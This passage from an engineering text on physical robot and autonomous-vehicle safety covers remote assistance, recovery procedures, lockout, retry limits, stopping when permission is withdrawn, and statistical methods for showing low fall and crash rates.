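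None of the seven disclosed how often their staff help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate the queue or tell how much spare capacity a company has. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person replies. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

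All seven say their vehicles will not follow dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of a case that federal investigators examined, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The ability to refuse advice protects better against collisions than against misunderstandings, because a car can detect a cyclist and reject a path that would hit them, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked when it was unsure.

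Markey also objects to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Congressman Buddy Carter asked the US Transportation Department to investigate them. Working from Manila or elsewhere overseas adds a tenth of a second of delay, which matters little when a person takes several seconds to answer. The school bus case suggests that knowledge of traffic law where the cars drive is a more serious concern. However, Markey's office does not know whether the worker in that case held an American licence. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for a team in the United States.

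Work schedules also vary. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. Mackworth's half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to either company, because their staff answer requests rather than watch for rare signals. But a 12-hour night shift is tiring, and fatigue makes staff more likely to give wrong answers.

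### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and his office says he is working on legislation.

California adopted the most detailed state rules in April 2026. They distinguish remote assistants, who give a vehicle information, advice or new goals, from remote drivers, who perform some of the steering or braking in real time (defined in the January draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). Remote drivers need a state permit and three years with a valid licence. Remote assistants need a valid licence and training for each type of request, and must be able to immobilise the vehicle. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of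 Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements from test vehicles to commercial fleets.

Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to order its vehicles out. It must also report vehicles that become immobilised.

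The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency crews, not to requests from the cars, but it is still demanding. In the example warehouse, 12% of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds with three helpers, and 3% would with four. For requests from cars, a company only has to describe how it decides how many assistants should be available. California sets no minimum number and does not prescribe a test of what happens when all the cars in a fleet request help at once, which is the situation that overwhelmed Waymo.

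Other jurisdictions also regulate remote supervision. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will limit the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, such as a warehouse robot, to starting it, stopping it or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only if they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. A deployer who planned to have remote staff drive warehouse robots all day would therefore need to check whether this counts as supervision.

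### Remote operators in the home

Some companies sell home robots that rely on remote operators for tasks they cannot yet do alone. 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For a chore that NEO has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot for *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You* (2025), and a person controlled it in every task she saw. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge.

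Remote control lets customers use a robot before its software is ready, and the recordings help to train that software. But it also lets a stranger look around the home and handle the household's belongings. At the launch, 1X said that owners would have to approve each session, could mark rooms as off limits and could have the software blur people. These measures protect the owner better than they protect a visiting friend, who may not know that anyone is watching. Robotaxi companies such as Motional, whose remote staff can access the car's exterior cameras but not its interior ones, can limit the intrusion more easily. A home robot's operators have to see inside the home because that is where the robot needs help.

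In 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that private photographs taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. Contract workers who labelled the images for training had shared them in online groups. The testers had agreed to the recording and iRobot had a contract that required confidentiality, but neither kept the pictures private. Such a leak is also irreversible, because nobody can recall a photograph once strangers have copied it. The safest protection for a home robot is to send the operator as little as possible, such as a picture of the jammed dishwasher with the rest of the kitchen cropped out.

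## Recovering the robot and the work

*Physical AI* distinguishes three meanings of "recovery": removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions that the task needs, and resuming the task. If a robot in the example warehouse loses its grip on a tote, it removes the danger of a fall by kneeling. A worker then restores the conditions by clearing up the spilled bottles and checking the gripper. The robot resumes the task when it sets off again.

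Success at one of these does not guarantee the next. A robot can kneel safely for hours beside a tote that nobody can deliver. Doing them in the wrong order is worse. The Cruise car moved off to clear the lane while a woman was still underneath it.

Rebooting a robot restores only its software. The saved plan may depend on the gripper holding a tote and the aisle being clear. Either may have changed, so the robot has to check its gripper and surroundings before it reuses the plan.

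### What to do after a stop

A reasonable procedure for the example warehouse would be:

1. Isolate the energy. Staff keep the other robots away, support the stopped one if it might topple, and disconnect its battery. They also release springs and compressed air, which can still move a limb.
2. Release anyone trapped. This comes first if waiting would make the injury worse. Staff need to know beforehand how to open the gripper and move the joints by hand.
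3. Keep the data. Somebody copies the logs and camera images before anyone reboots the robot, since a reboot may erase them.
4. Find the cause.
5. Inspect the goods and the robot. A tote that may hold a punctured battery goes somewhere isolated.
6. Restart the robot by a deliberate act.

How a robot should recover from an error depends on what caused it. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot that grasps a sharp object wrongly. The light may have been poor, something may have blocked the camera, or the arm may have drifted from its intended position. A small correction is enough if electrical noise caused the drift, but if a motor has failed, the robot needs repair, because sending it back to work would repeat the error.

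A robot should not restart as a side effect of another action. The technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. To prevent such restarts, machinery standards separate the reset, which only permits a restart, from the start command. Whoever gives that command should be outside the danger zone and able to see all of it. ISO guidance does let a robot resume automatically after some stops, for example when a person has walked past and left. Automatic resumption suits stops whose cause is known and harmless.

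Old commands can also restart a robot. In the navigation system *NavGPT-3* (2026), every command carries the version number of the permission it was issued under. The number goes up whenever the robot loses its permission, so a command queued before the stop is no longer valid. The robot can move again only after the stop is cleared and it has fresh sensor readings and a new permission.

An empty instruction does not reliably keep a robot with a learned controller still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that one controller, given no instruction, still completed the test's designated task in 6.5% of runs. That figure understates the problem because it excludes runs in which the robot did some other task. Permission to move should therefore come from a separate program that blocks the motors by default.

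### Why clearing a fault is dangerous

Robert Williams died while he was looking into a malfunction. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents likewise happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, repair and adjustment. A worker who clears a fault has to go where the guards normally keep people out, and the repair may restore the signal the robot needs to start moving. Other people can also start the robot. In another of OSHA's cases, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing a robot, and its arm struck the worker's hand.

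The standard protection is lockout, in which the worker cuts off the machine's energy and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* (short for lockout/tagout) names the dangers that lockout addresses: unexpected power, unexpected start-up and the release of stored energy.

Lockout is harder with a mobile robot because it carries its own battery and has no wall switch to padlock. The robot needs a battery disconnect that accepts a lock. A two-legged robot also has to kneel or hang from a hoist before anyone disconnects its battery. A padlock on one robot doesn't stop the other 49, and one of them may drive into the worker from behind. The example warehouse therefore also needs guarded access, such as a gate that stops every robot in the aisle when it opens. The robots stay out until the worker has left, closed the gate and reset it.

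Some faults are visible only with the power on. When checking for these, OSHA says the robot should be in manual mode, in which the person beside it controls its movement and it normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Some automatic safeguards may be off in this mode, and a balancing robot can topple even at low speed, so the hoist should stay attached.

People skip these steps when they are in a hurry or know the machine too well. OSHA lists time pressure as a hazard and calls overfamiliarity the most common human error. Skipping the steps saves very little time. Suppose a lockout takes ten minutes and stops five robots (invented figures). Locking out all 100 times a year that an error brings a worker within reach of a moving robot would take up 83 robot-hours, enough to handle about 8,300 of the year's 20 million totes.

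OSHA's manual still relies on the 2012 American standard for industrial robots, which contains little about mobile robots. A newer standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, covers the duties of companies that use them, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

### How often a robot should try again

Many failures need no person at all, because the robot can simply repeat the attempt. If each attempt fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is

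0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Retries can also hide how often a robot's first attempts fail. *Physical AI* warns that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt. A robot allowed three independent tries will succeed about 90% of the time even if each try has only a 54% chance of success.

However, failures are rarely independent. If a strap holds the tote to the shelf, the third attempt will fail like the first. If every failure had such a lasting cause, all three attempts would still fail 1 time in 20, so retrying would not help. Suppose instead that 1% of totes have a lasting problem and the other failures are random. The first attempt still fails 5% of the time, but all three fail about 1 time in 99, some 80 times as often as they would if failures were independent.

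Each failure is also evidence that the problem is lasting. After one failure, the chance that it is lasting is 1% divided by 5%, or 20%. After two, the chance is 86%, so the next attempt will probably fail too.

This gives a retry limit. Let *s* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *h* the cost of calling a person, *c* the cost of the attempt and *D* the average damage done by a failed one. Another attempt is worthwhile only if

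*sh* > *c* + (1 − *s*)*D*.

In the example warehouse, help costs $1.50, an average error destroys $0.40 worth of goods, and an attempt takes $0.05 worth of robot time (all figures are invented).

| Failed attempts so far | Chance of a lasting cause | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 77% | $1.15 | $0.14 |
| 2 | 86% | 13% | $0.20 | $0.40 |
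| 3 | 99% | 0.6% | $0.01 | $0.45 |

The robot should retry once, then call someone if the retry fails. If the tote held only towels, which a failed grasp cannot damage, the expected cost would fall to 5 cents and a second retry would be worthwhile. If it held a $20,000 instrument with a 1% risk of breakage per failed attempt, even the first retry would cost about $46 on average and save only $1.15. A robot that may have touched a person should not retry until somebody has checked, whatever the formula gives.

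The limit assumes that the robot repeats the same movement. Retrying with a different grip or camera angle is more useful because it makes the attempts less alike.

### Layers of recovery in a nuclear glovebox

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin apply this thinking to gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material through thick gloves. A robot, often inside a protective sleeve, can do the handling instead. A typical job is to empty a sealed canister of old waste and sort the contents, which are unknown until the canister is opened. The robot's makers therefore cannot fully specify the task in advance or expect it to go without errors. A bad grip on a sharp object would be a minor problem elsewhere, but in a glovebox it can pierce the sleeve or even breach the cabinet.

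They doubt the usual yardstick for such robots, which is to match human performance. People informally put that at 95%, a figure that Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin suspect comes from tests such as labelling pictures or answering easy questions. Those tests score a single decision. At work, people notice many of their mistakes and correct them. If a person fails at 5% of tasks and then fails to recover from 5% of those failures, only

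5% × 5% = 0.25%

of the tasks end badly. A robot that matched the person's first attempts but never recovered would therefore do 20 times worse.

The proposed remedy is to add layers of recovery, following the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm occurs only when the holes in every layer line up. The robot compares what it senses with a description of the task, corrects the errors it can and reports the rest. People can also report errors to the robot, since they often spot them sooner than it does.

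The argument is sound, but its failure estimate is optimistic for the same reason as the retry calculation. Gloveboxes have small, often clouded windows, and the poor view that causes a mistake can also hide it. If recovery failed half the time in such conditions, 2.5% of tasks would end badly, ten times the quoted figure. Later layers also can't put back all the radioactive dust once it has escaped from the cabinet, so preventing a breach still needs its own low error rate. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin offer a starting design and have not tested it.

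### A robot that learns from being rescued

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports test results for a system with one controller trained to do a task and a separate one trained to clear up after failures. Most training data show only successes, so an ordinary controller is poorly prepared for a ring stuck on the tip of a peg, and trying again often leaves the ring where it is. To create examples of failure and recovery, an AI agent built a simulated copy of the workstation, failed at the tasks there and developed 25 ways to recover, such as pushing down the stuck ring.

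On the real two-armed robots, an AI model that interprets images watches four camera views. The cycle runs as follows:

1. Every 10 seconds, the monitor compares recent images with the starting scene and judges whether the robot needs help.
2. If the robot has stalled but disturbed nothing, a person takes over and finishes the task.
3. If something is out of place, the recovery controller gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds, provided it has learned a suitable correction. Otherwise, or if the attempt fails, a person puts the scene right.
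4. After a recovery by the robot, the monitor checks that the scene is usable, and the task controller starts again.

After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task, which prevents endless retries. A display at the workstation turns red to call the operator, who controls the robot using a second pair of arms. The system saves the person's correction as a training example for whichever controller needed it.

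The monitor's median response time for the check in step 1 is 4.5 seconds, and the robot keeps moving during that time. Up to 10 seconds can also pass between a failure and the next check, so a failure typically continues for about 5 to 15 seconds before the system responds.

Liu and colleagues tested four tasks, including packing a pencil box and drawing a mahjong tile, with 20 trials of each. The original controller succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Further training on the collected examples raised this to 77.5%, and adding the recovery controller raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making fewer mistakes in the first place. Recovery added 8 successes in 80 trials, so chance could explain much of that gain, although all four tasks improved.

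People also had to step in less often. On the mahjong task, they took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven runs are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, since a robot that needed it in a third of runs would still complete seven in a row without it about one time in 17. In a later session, one operator looked after four robots at once, and human control took up 11% of the robots' combined time, which is a little under half of the operator's time.

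One weakness is that the same AI model detects the failure and approves the repair. If it wrongly approves a repair, the robot carries on and the bad recovery becomes a training example. A deployer could have a person check a sample of the approved recoveries before each round of training.

### Falling well and getting up again

A two-legged robot that has fallen must get upright before it can recover anything else. When the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot drops 0.9 metres, it releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules, which an outstretched wrist is poorly suited to absorb. If the robot can bend its knees and gently lower its centre of mass to 0.5 metres before it loses control, the rest of the fall releases about 340 joules.

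Engineers at the Japanese research institute AIST used this idea in the early 2000s on HRP-2P, a humanoid the size of a small adult. They borrowed from *ukemi*, the judo technique of falling safely. When the robot fell backwards, it bent its knees, then straightened its legs to slow its descent just before landing on a padded hip. By 2003 it could fall over and stand up again.

Newer robots learn how to get up in simulation. In 2025, Xialin He and colleagues at the University of Illinois trained a Unitree G1 to get up from its back and its front. Their program first searched for any motion that worked, then learned a slower, smoother version that the real robot could perform.

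These skills reduce repairs and save staff time, but they do not make a fall near people acceptable. The landing that best protects the robot may put its weight on a worker, so steering the fall away from people has to take priority over protecting the robot. Getting up is dangerous too, because the robot swings its arms and may topple again, possibly onto someone who has come to help. The example warehouse should treat getting up as a restart, with someone confirming that the area is clear and the robot testing its joints and sensors before it moves. If the first attempt fails, staff should use the hoist, since each further fall can cause more damage.

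### When permission ends in mid-task

A robot that is working properly may still have to stop mid-task because it is no longer allowed to continue, such as when a manager closes an aisle or a customer cancels an order. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe but unauthorised. But stopping partway through the action can create a danger that would not have arisen if the robot had finished it or never started.

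Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, which should not freeze with the patient in the air when its permission is withdrawn. They propose that the robot switch to a restricted mode, slow down and continue only to a safe intermediate point, such as the patient back on the bed. It then asks a qualified person to take over, and makes a controlled stop if nobody does so within a set time. A collision or excessive force overrides this procedure and may call for an immediate power cut, although that would not suit a balancing robot. Eide and Holt have not tested the procedure, and they leave open whether withdrawing permission counts as a safety function. A deployer should assume that it does if people's safety depends on it.

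Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) show how much the way a robot stops matters in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*. They simulated a 30-tonne excavator and closed the dump site just before the machine released its load. When the software checked permission only at the start, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil landed on the closed site. They compared two ways of stopping, one that froze the commanded position at once and one that slowed the machine along a planned path while curling the bucket back.

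| | Freeze | Planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Soil on the closed site, if permission ended before dumping | None | None |
| Soil on the closed site, if it ended during dumping (maximum) | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Backward swing after a stop while turning | 24.9° | 0.05° |
| Time to settle after a stop while turning | 6.3 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Freezing spilled less soil than the planned stop during dumping, but freezing while the machine was turning overloaded the motor and made the loaded arm swing back, so neither method is best throughout the task. The planned stop also carried the arm up to 33° further round, so it needs clear space ahead. The simulation paused while the software calculated the path, typically for 0.14 seconds, whereas a real excavator would have kept moving.

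A deployer should therefore choose an exit for each stage of a task before the robot starts work. For the example warehouse, the plan could be:

| When permission ends | Exit |
|---|---|
| Walking with empty hands | Leave the aisle, kneel and wait |
| Reaching for a tote | Draw the arms back, then kneel |
| A tote halfway off the shelf | Push it back, or finish lifting it if it would tip |
| Carrying a tote | Put it down on the nearest clear surface |
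| A tote halfway onto the conveyor | Finish the transfer |
| A person within reach | Stand still and hold the load until they have moved away |

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such a plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. The deployer should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit. Random tests can easily miss short stages. Each robot spends 36 seconds on a tote, so if the tote is halfway off the shelf for one of those seconds, it takes over 100 random withdrawals to have a 95% chance that at least one falls within that second. Aiming some of the tests at moments like this is quicker.

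A robot should not regain its permission just because the reason for withdrawing it has gone. When the simulated site reopened, the excavator needed a new authorisation and a newly planned movement, and it completed the job in all 96 supervised runs. Eide and Holt propose a slower return for a robot that lost its permission because it behaved badly. First a person confirms every action that matters, then the robot goes through a supervised trial, and then an audit examines what went wrong and whether the repair worked. They want the rules for restoring permission to be as clear as the rules for suspending it, because an operator who expects every suspension to be permanent has a reason to hide problems.

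## Testing whether the rate has been met

Even with a planned exit for every stage of a task, a robot may fall. The example warehouse accepts at most one uncontrolled fall per 100,000 robot-hours, a limit it derived from its workers' risk of death. To show that its robots meet the limit, it can run them and count the falls. Even a count of zero, the best possible result, is weaker evidence than it seems.

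### The rule of three

Suppose that falls happen at random at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is

e^(−*rn*),

which drops to 5% when *rn* reaches 3.0. A robot that fell more often than 3/*n* times an hour would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Engineers call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three.

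To show at most one fall per 100,000 hours, the warehouse needs 300,000 hours without a fall, which takes its 50 robots a year and a half. Agility Robotics' robots have logged about 65,000 hours. Even if none had fallen uncontrollably, that would show only that such falls happen less than once in about 22,000 hours.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% describes the test rather than the robot, and means that a robot worse than the limit would have passed at most 5% of the time. If 20 manufacturers each tested a robot that fell exactly once per 100,000 hours, one of them would pass on average. Even a robot that falls only once per million hours has a 26% chance of falling during the test. After a single fall, the upper limit rises to 4.7/*n*, and the warehouse needs about 474,000 hours in all. A manufacturer may be tempted to fix something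 after each fall and start counting again from zero. With enough restarts, a robot that never improves will get through 300,000 hours by luck.

The rule also works for attempts. If a robot makes 3,000 stops without toppling, it probably topples in fewer than one stop in 1,000. At one stop a minute, the test takes 50 hours. But the result applies only to the kinds of stop tested.

### Why testing runs out of time

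With the pessimistic guesses about how often falls kill, the limit becomes one fall per 2 million hours, and the test would take the warehouse 30 years. Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so engineers who ran 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

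Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

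Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours with a probability of

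*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is therefore only 50%. After 300,000 hours without a fall, the operator of the example warehouse could be 95% confident of no falls in the next 15,800 hours, which its robots together work in less than a month.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark for driverless cars. To show that they were no worse, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

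Fleets have grown since then. *Certified Control* (2021) credits Waymo with 20 million miles, and Waymo reports 271.3 million without a human driver by June 2026. The company says this is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Comparing rates of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. By the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

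Some tests are still useful despite these arguments. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below one failure in 10 million hours, and the warehouse's limit on falls is 100 times less strict. A single robot would need 75 years to show that it meets this limit, but a fleet can do so if its design stays the same for long enough.

### Starting with some confidence

A manufacturer that has built similar robots before can use Bayesian statistics to combine that experience with the test results. The answer depends on what the engineer believed before the test, however, and few engineers can justify a detailed belief about every possible failure rate. In the version of conservative Bayesian inference that *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes, the engineer states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable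 assumptions that fit them.

Suppose the engineer is confident, with probability *c*, that the robot meets a strict goal of *g* falls an hour. The warehouse needs only the looser limit *L*. In the worst case, a robot that meets the goal only just does so, and a robot that misses it is only just over the limit. After *n* hours without a fall, the engineer's confidence that the robot is within the limit is then at least

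*c*e^(−*gn*) / (*c*e^(−*gn*) + (1 − *c*)e^(−*Ln*)).

If the goal is one fall per million hours and the engineer starts 90% confident, she needs about 83,000 hours to reach 95%, so the warehouse would finish in five months instead of 18. If she starts 50% confident, she needs 327,000 hours, which is more than the rule of three requires.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial 90%, and that figure needs evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded for all *m* earlier products, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will succeed is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). To justify 90%, a manufacturer would need eight earlier robots, each shown to fall no more than once in a million hours, and no maker of two-legged robots has such a record.

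Poor records can also make the calculation unreliable. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show that a safety monitor failed but not how, so a needless stop and a missed pedestrian look the same. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

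### Minor events, simulation and proof

Testers can also save time by counting an event more frequent than the accident. If the warehouse's robots stumble once in 1,000 hours (an invented rate), half a year of work produces 100 stumbles, enough to estimate the stumble rate to within about 20%. If one stumble in 100 ends in a fall, the robots fall once per 100,000 hours. This estimate assumes that the share of stumbles that end in falls stays constant. A new balance program might prevent most small stumbles but none of the bad ones, and then the stumble count would drop while the robots kept falling as often as before.

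Waymo's figures show how inaccurate it can be to forecast serious crashes from less serious ones. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers over the same distance. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over that distance, so the same reduction would have left Waymo with about 10. It had 3. The forecast was too high here, but it could be too low for another machine. Automation also changes the mix of crashes. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but only by 48% in front-to-rear collisions. Some severe failures have no minor version, so Cruise could have counted minor collisions for years without learning that its car would pull over with a person underneath.

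Simulation can repeat rare situations many times. Suppose a simulated robot steps on loose shrink-wrap 10,000 times and falls 10 times. If a real robot steps on shrink-wrap once in 100 hours, the simulation covers the equivalent of a million hours and predicts one such fall per 100,000 hours. But if real shrink-wrap is more slippery than the simulated kind and causes a fall one time in 100, the true rate is ten times the limit. The simulation also leaves out any hazard its programmers did not think of.

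Simulation is therefore better at showing that a machine is dangerous than that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving program, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. The program showed only 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Rejecting such a program does not take hundreds of millions of miles of testing. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations.

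Engineers can also reduce the testing needed by using proof to verify a simple safety layer separately from the learned controller. Suppose the controller walks towards a person less than once in 100 hours, which 300 hours without such an event would show. If engineers can also show that the safety layer fails to stop it at most once in 10,000 times, a collision happens less than once in a million hours. Showing this by testing the whole robot would take 3 million hours without a collision. *Certified Control* proposes a layer that is small enough to verify because it does not interpret the scene itself. The main controller has to supply evidence that its next movement is safe, and the layer only checks that evidence.

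Multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities works only if the parts fail independently, which they may not do if they share a camera. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain errors and that it applies only to a description of the machine. Computer checking has greatly reduced such errors since 1993, but it cannot show that the description matches the actual floor, sensors and people. The layer also gives little protection against falls, since it relies on the balance program to stop the robot.

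### Testing the fallback

In ordinary service a fallback may act so rarely that years of work say little about it. Testers therefore cause the trouble themselves, a practice called fault injection. They do it with the robot on a slack hoist and with dummies in place of people. A programme for the example warehouse could look like this:

| Test | What the testers do | What they check |
|---|---|---|
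| Injected fault | Disable a motor, freeze the computer or corrupt a message | Whether the robot notices, how fast, and which fallback it chooses |
| Stop in the worst state | Trigger a stop with one foot in the air, a full tote at arm's length or shrink-wrap underfoot | Whether it stays up, and how far it travels |
| Blocked sensor | Smear the lens, dim the lights or repeat an old camera image | Whether it slows down before it reaches a dummy |
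| Lost network | Cut the connection to one robot, then to all 50 | Whether they stop safely and leave the fire exits clear |
| Absent helpers | Leave every request unanswered until the batteries run low | Whether each robot kneels while it still has the energy |

The faults used in the test should be hard to notice. For example, a camera that keeps sending the last good picture shows an empty aisle after somebody has walked into it. A disconnected camera is a weaker test because it sends no picture, which any program can detect.

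The timing of a stop matters as much as the fault. Stops at random moments can miss a short phase, just as random withdrawals of permission can. Suppose a robot topples in one out of ten stops during such a phase (an invented rate). Thirty test stops during that phase would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Testers can then calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each phase's rate by its share of all stops.

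Faults can also combine. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, so testing each fault and each pair in ten states takes 2,100 tests. At five minutes each, that is 175 hours of work, compared with 300,000 hours of waiting for falls. Fault injection shows only how the robot responds to a fault, so the warehouse still needs service records to learn how often the fault occurs.

A successful stop is harder to judge than a failed one. If the robot stops near a dummy, nobody can see whether it would have hit the dummy otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened. Assessors can, for example, replay the scene in a simulator without the stop, but the result then depends on the simulator.

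### The safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what such a case should cover and requires an independent assessment. According to Salako and Muhammad, it provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. It does not prescribe an acceptable failure rate, so the company has to choose one and defend it.

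Reviewers look for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is correct. In the example warehouse, they might find these (all invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one uncontrolled fall per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours without one | A third of the hours came before the last change to the balance program |
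| At most 5% of falls hit a worker | Recordings of where staff stand | The recordings come from a quiet month |
| At most 1% of hits kill | Impact tests with dummies | The dummies stood upright, but packers often kneel |
| Robots stop safely when the network fails | 300 tests | The testers disconnected one robot at a time |

Reviewers should also compare the case with the hazard table. If the table lists a battery fire and the case never mentions one, the comparison will show the gap, which a team that has spent months on falls may have missed. A hazard missing from both documents is much harder to find, so some reviewers should be people who did not help write either, including staff who clean and repair the robots.

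Each claim in the safety case should come with a measurement that could prove it wrong in service. Falls are too rare to show quickly whether 5% of them hit someone, but the warehouse can record how often a worker is within reach when a robot stumbles. If that share rises to 20%, the safety case is out of date even if nobody has been hurt. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that the argument must stay valid for as long as the vehicle is in service, and relies mainly on field evidence to keep it up to date.

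### Why old evidence loses value

A software update changes the robot slightly. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

Suppose the example warehouse updates its robots every month. Each version works about 16,700 hours across the fleet, so even if no robot fell, the warehouse could show only that this version falls less than once in 5,600 hours. To show that each version separately meets the limit, the warehouse would need 900 robots.

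Waymo pools the miles driven by successive software versions because splitting them would make the statistics too weak. The total shows how the service has affected safety so far, but a dangerous new version would barely change it at first. Waymo therefore assesses every new version against its own acceptance criteria before release. A warehouse should keep very little of its old evidence about falls after a change to the robot's balance program, but it could keep most of that evidence after an update to the barcode-reading program if it had checked that this program cannot affect the robot's movements.

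Moving a robot to a new site can weaken the evidence just as much, because its record on one kind of floor proves little about how it will perform on another. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American insurers' research institute IIHS, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure may be due to chance because the sample was small, but the average reduction of 68% would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco.

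Safety evidence gathered in one season may not fully apply in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and then faces spring and summer. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry over part of the earlier evidence, assuming that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old. This reduces the new driving needed, but a cautious reviewer would question that assumption.

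### Deploying in stages

A company needs long service from many robots before it can be confident in them, but it should not deploy many until it has that confidence. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem and concludes that a company has to decide whether to deploy while still uncertain, relying on testing, sound engineering, feedback from service and a good safety culture. Deploying in stages limits how many people are exposed to the risk in the meantime. Salako and Muhammad cite a method that bases each stage on a conservative forecast of how long the fleet will run without a failure.

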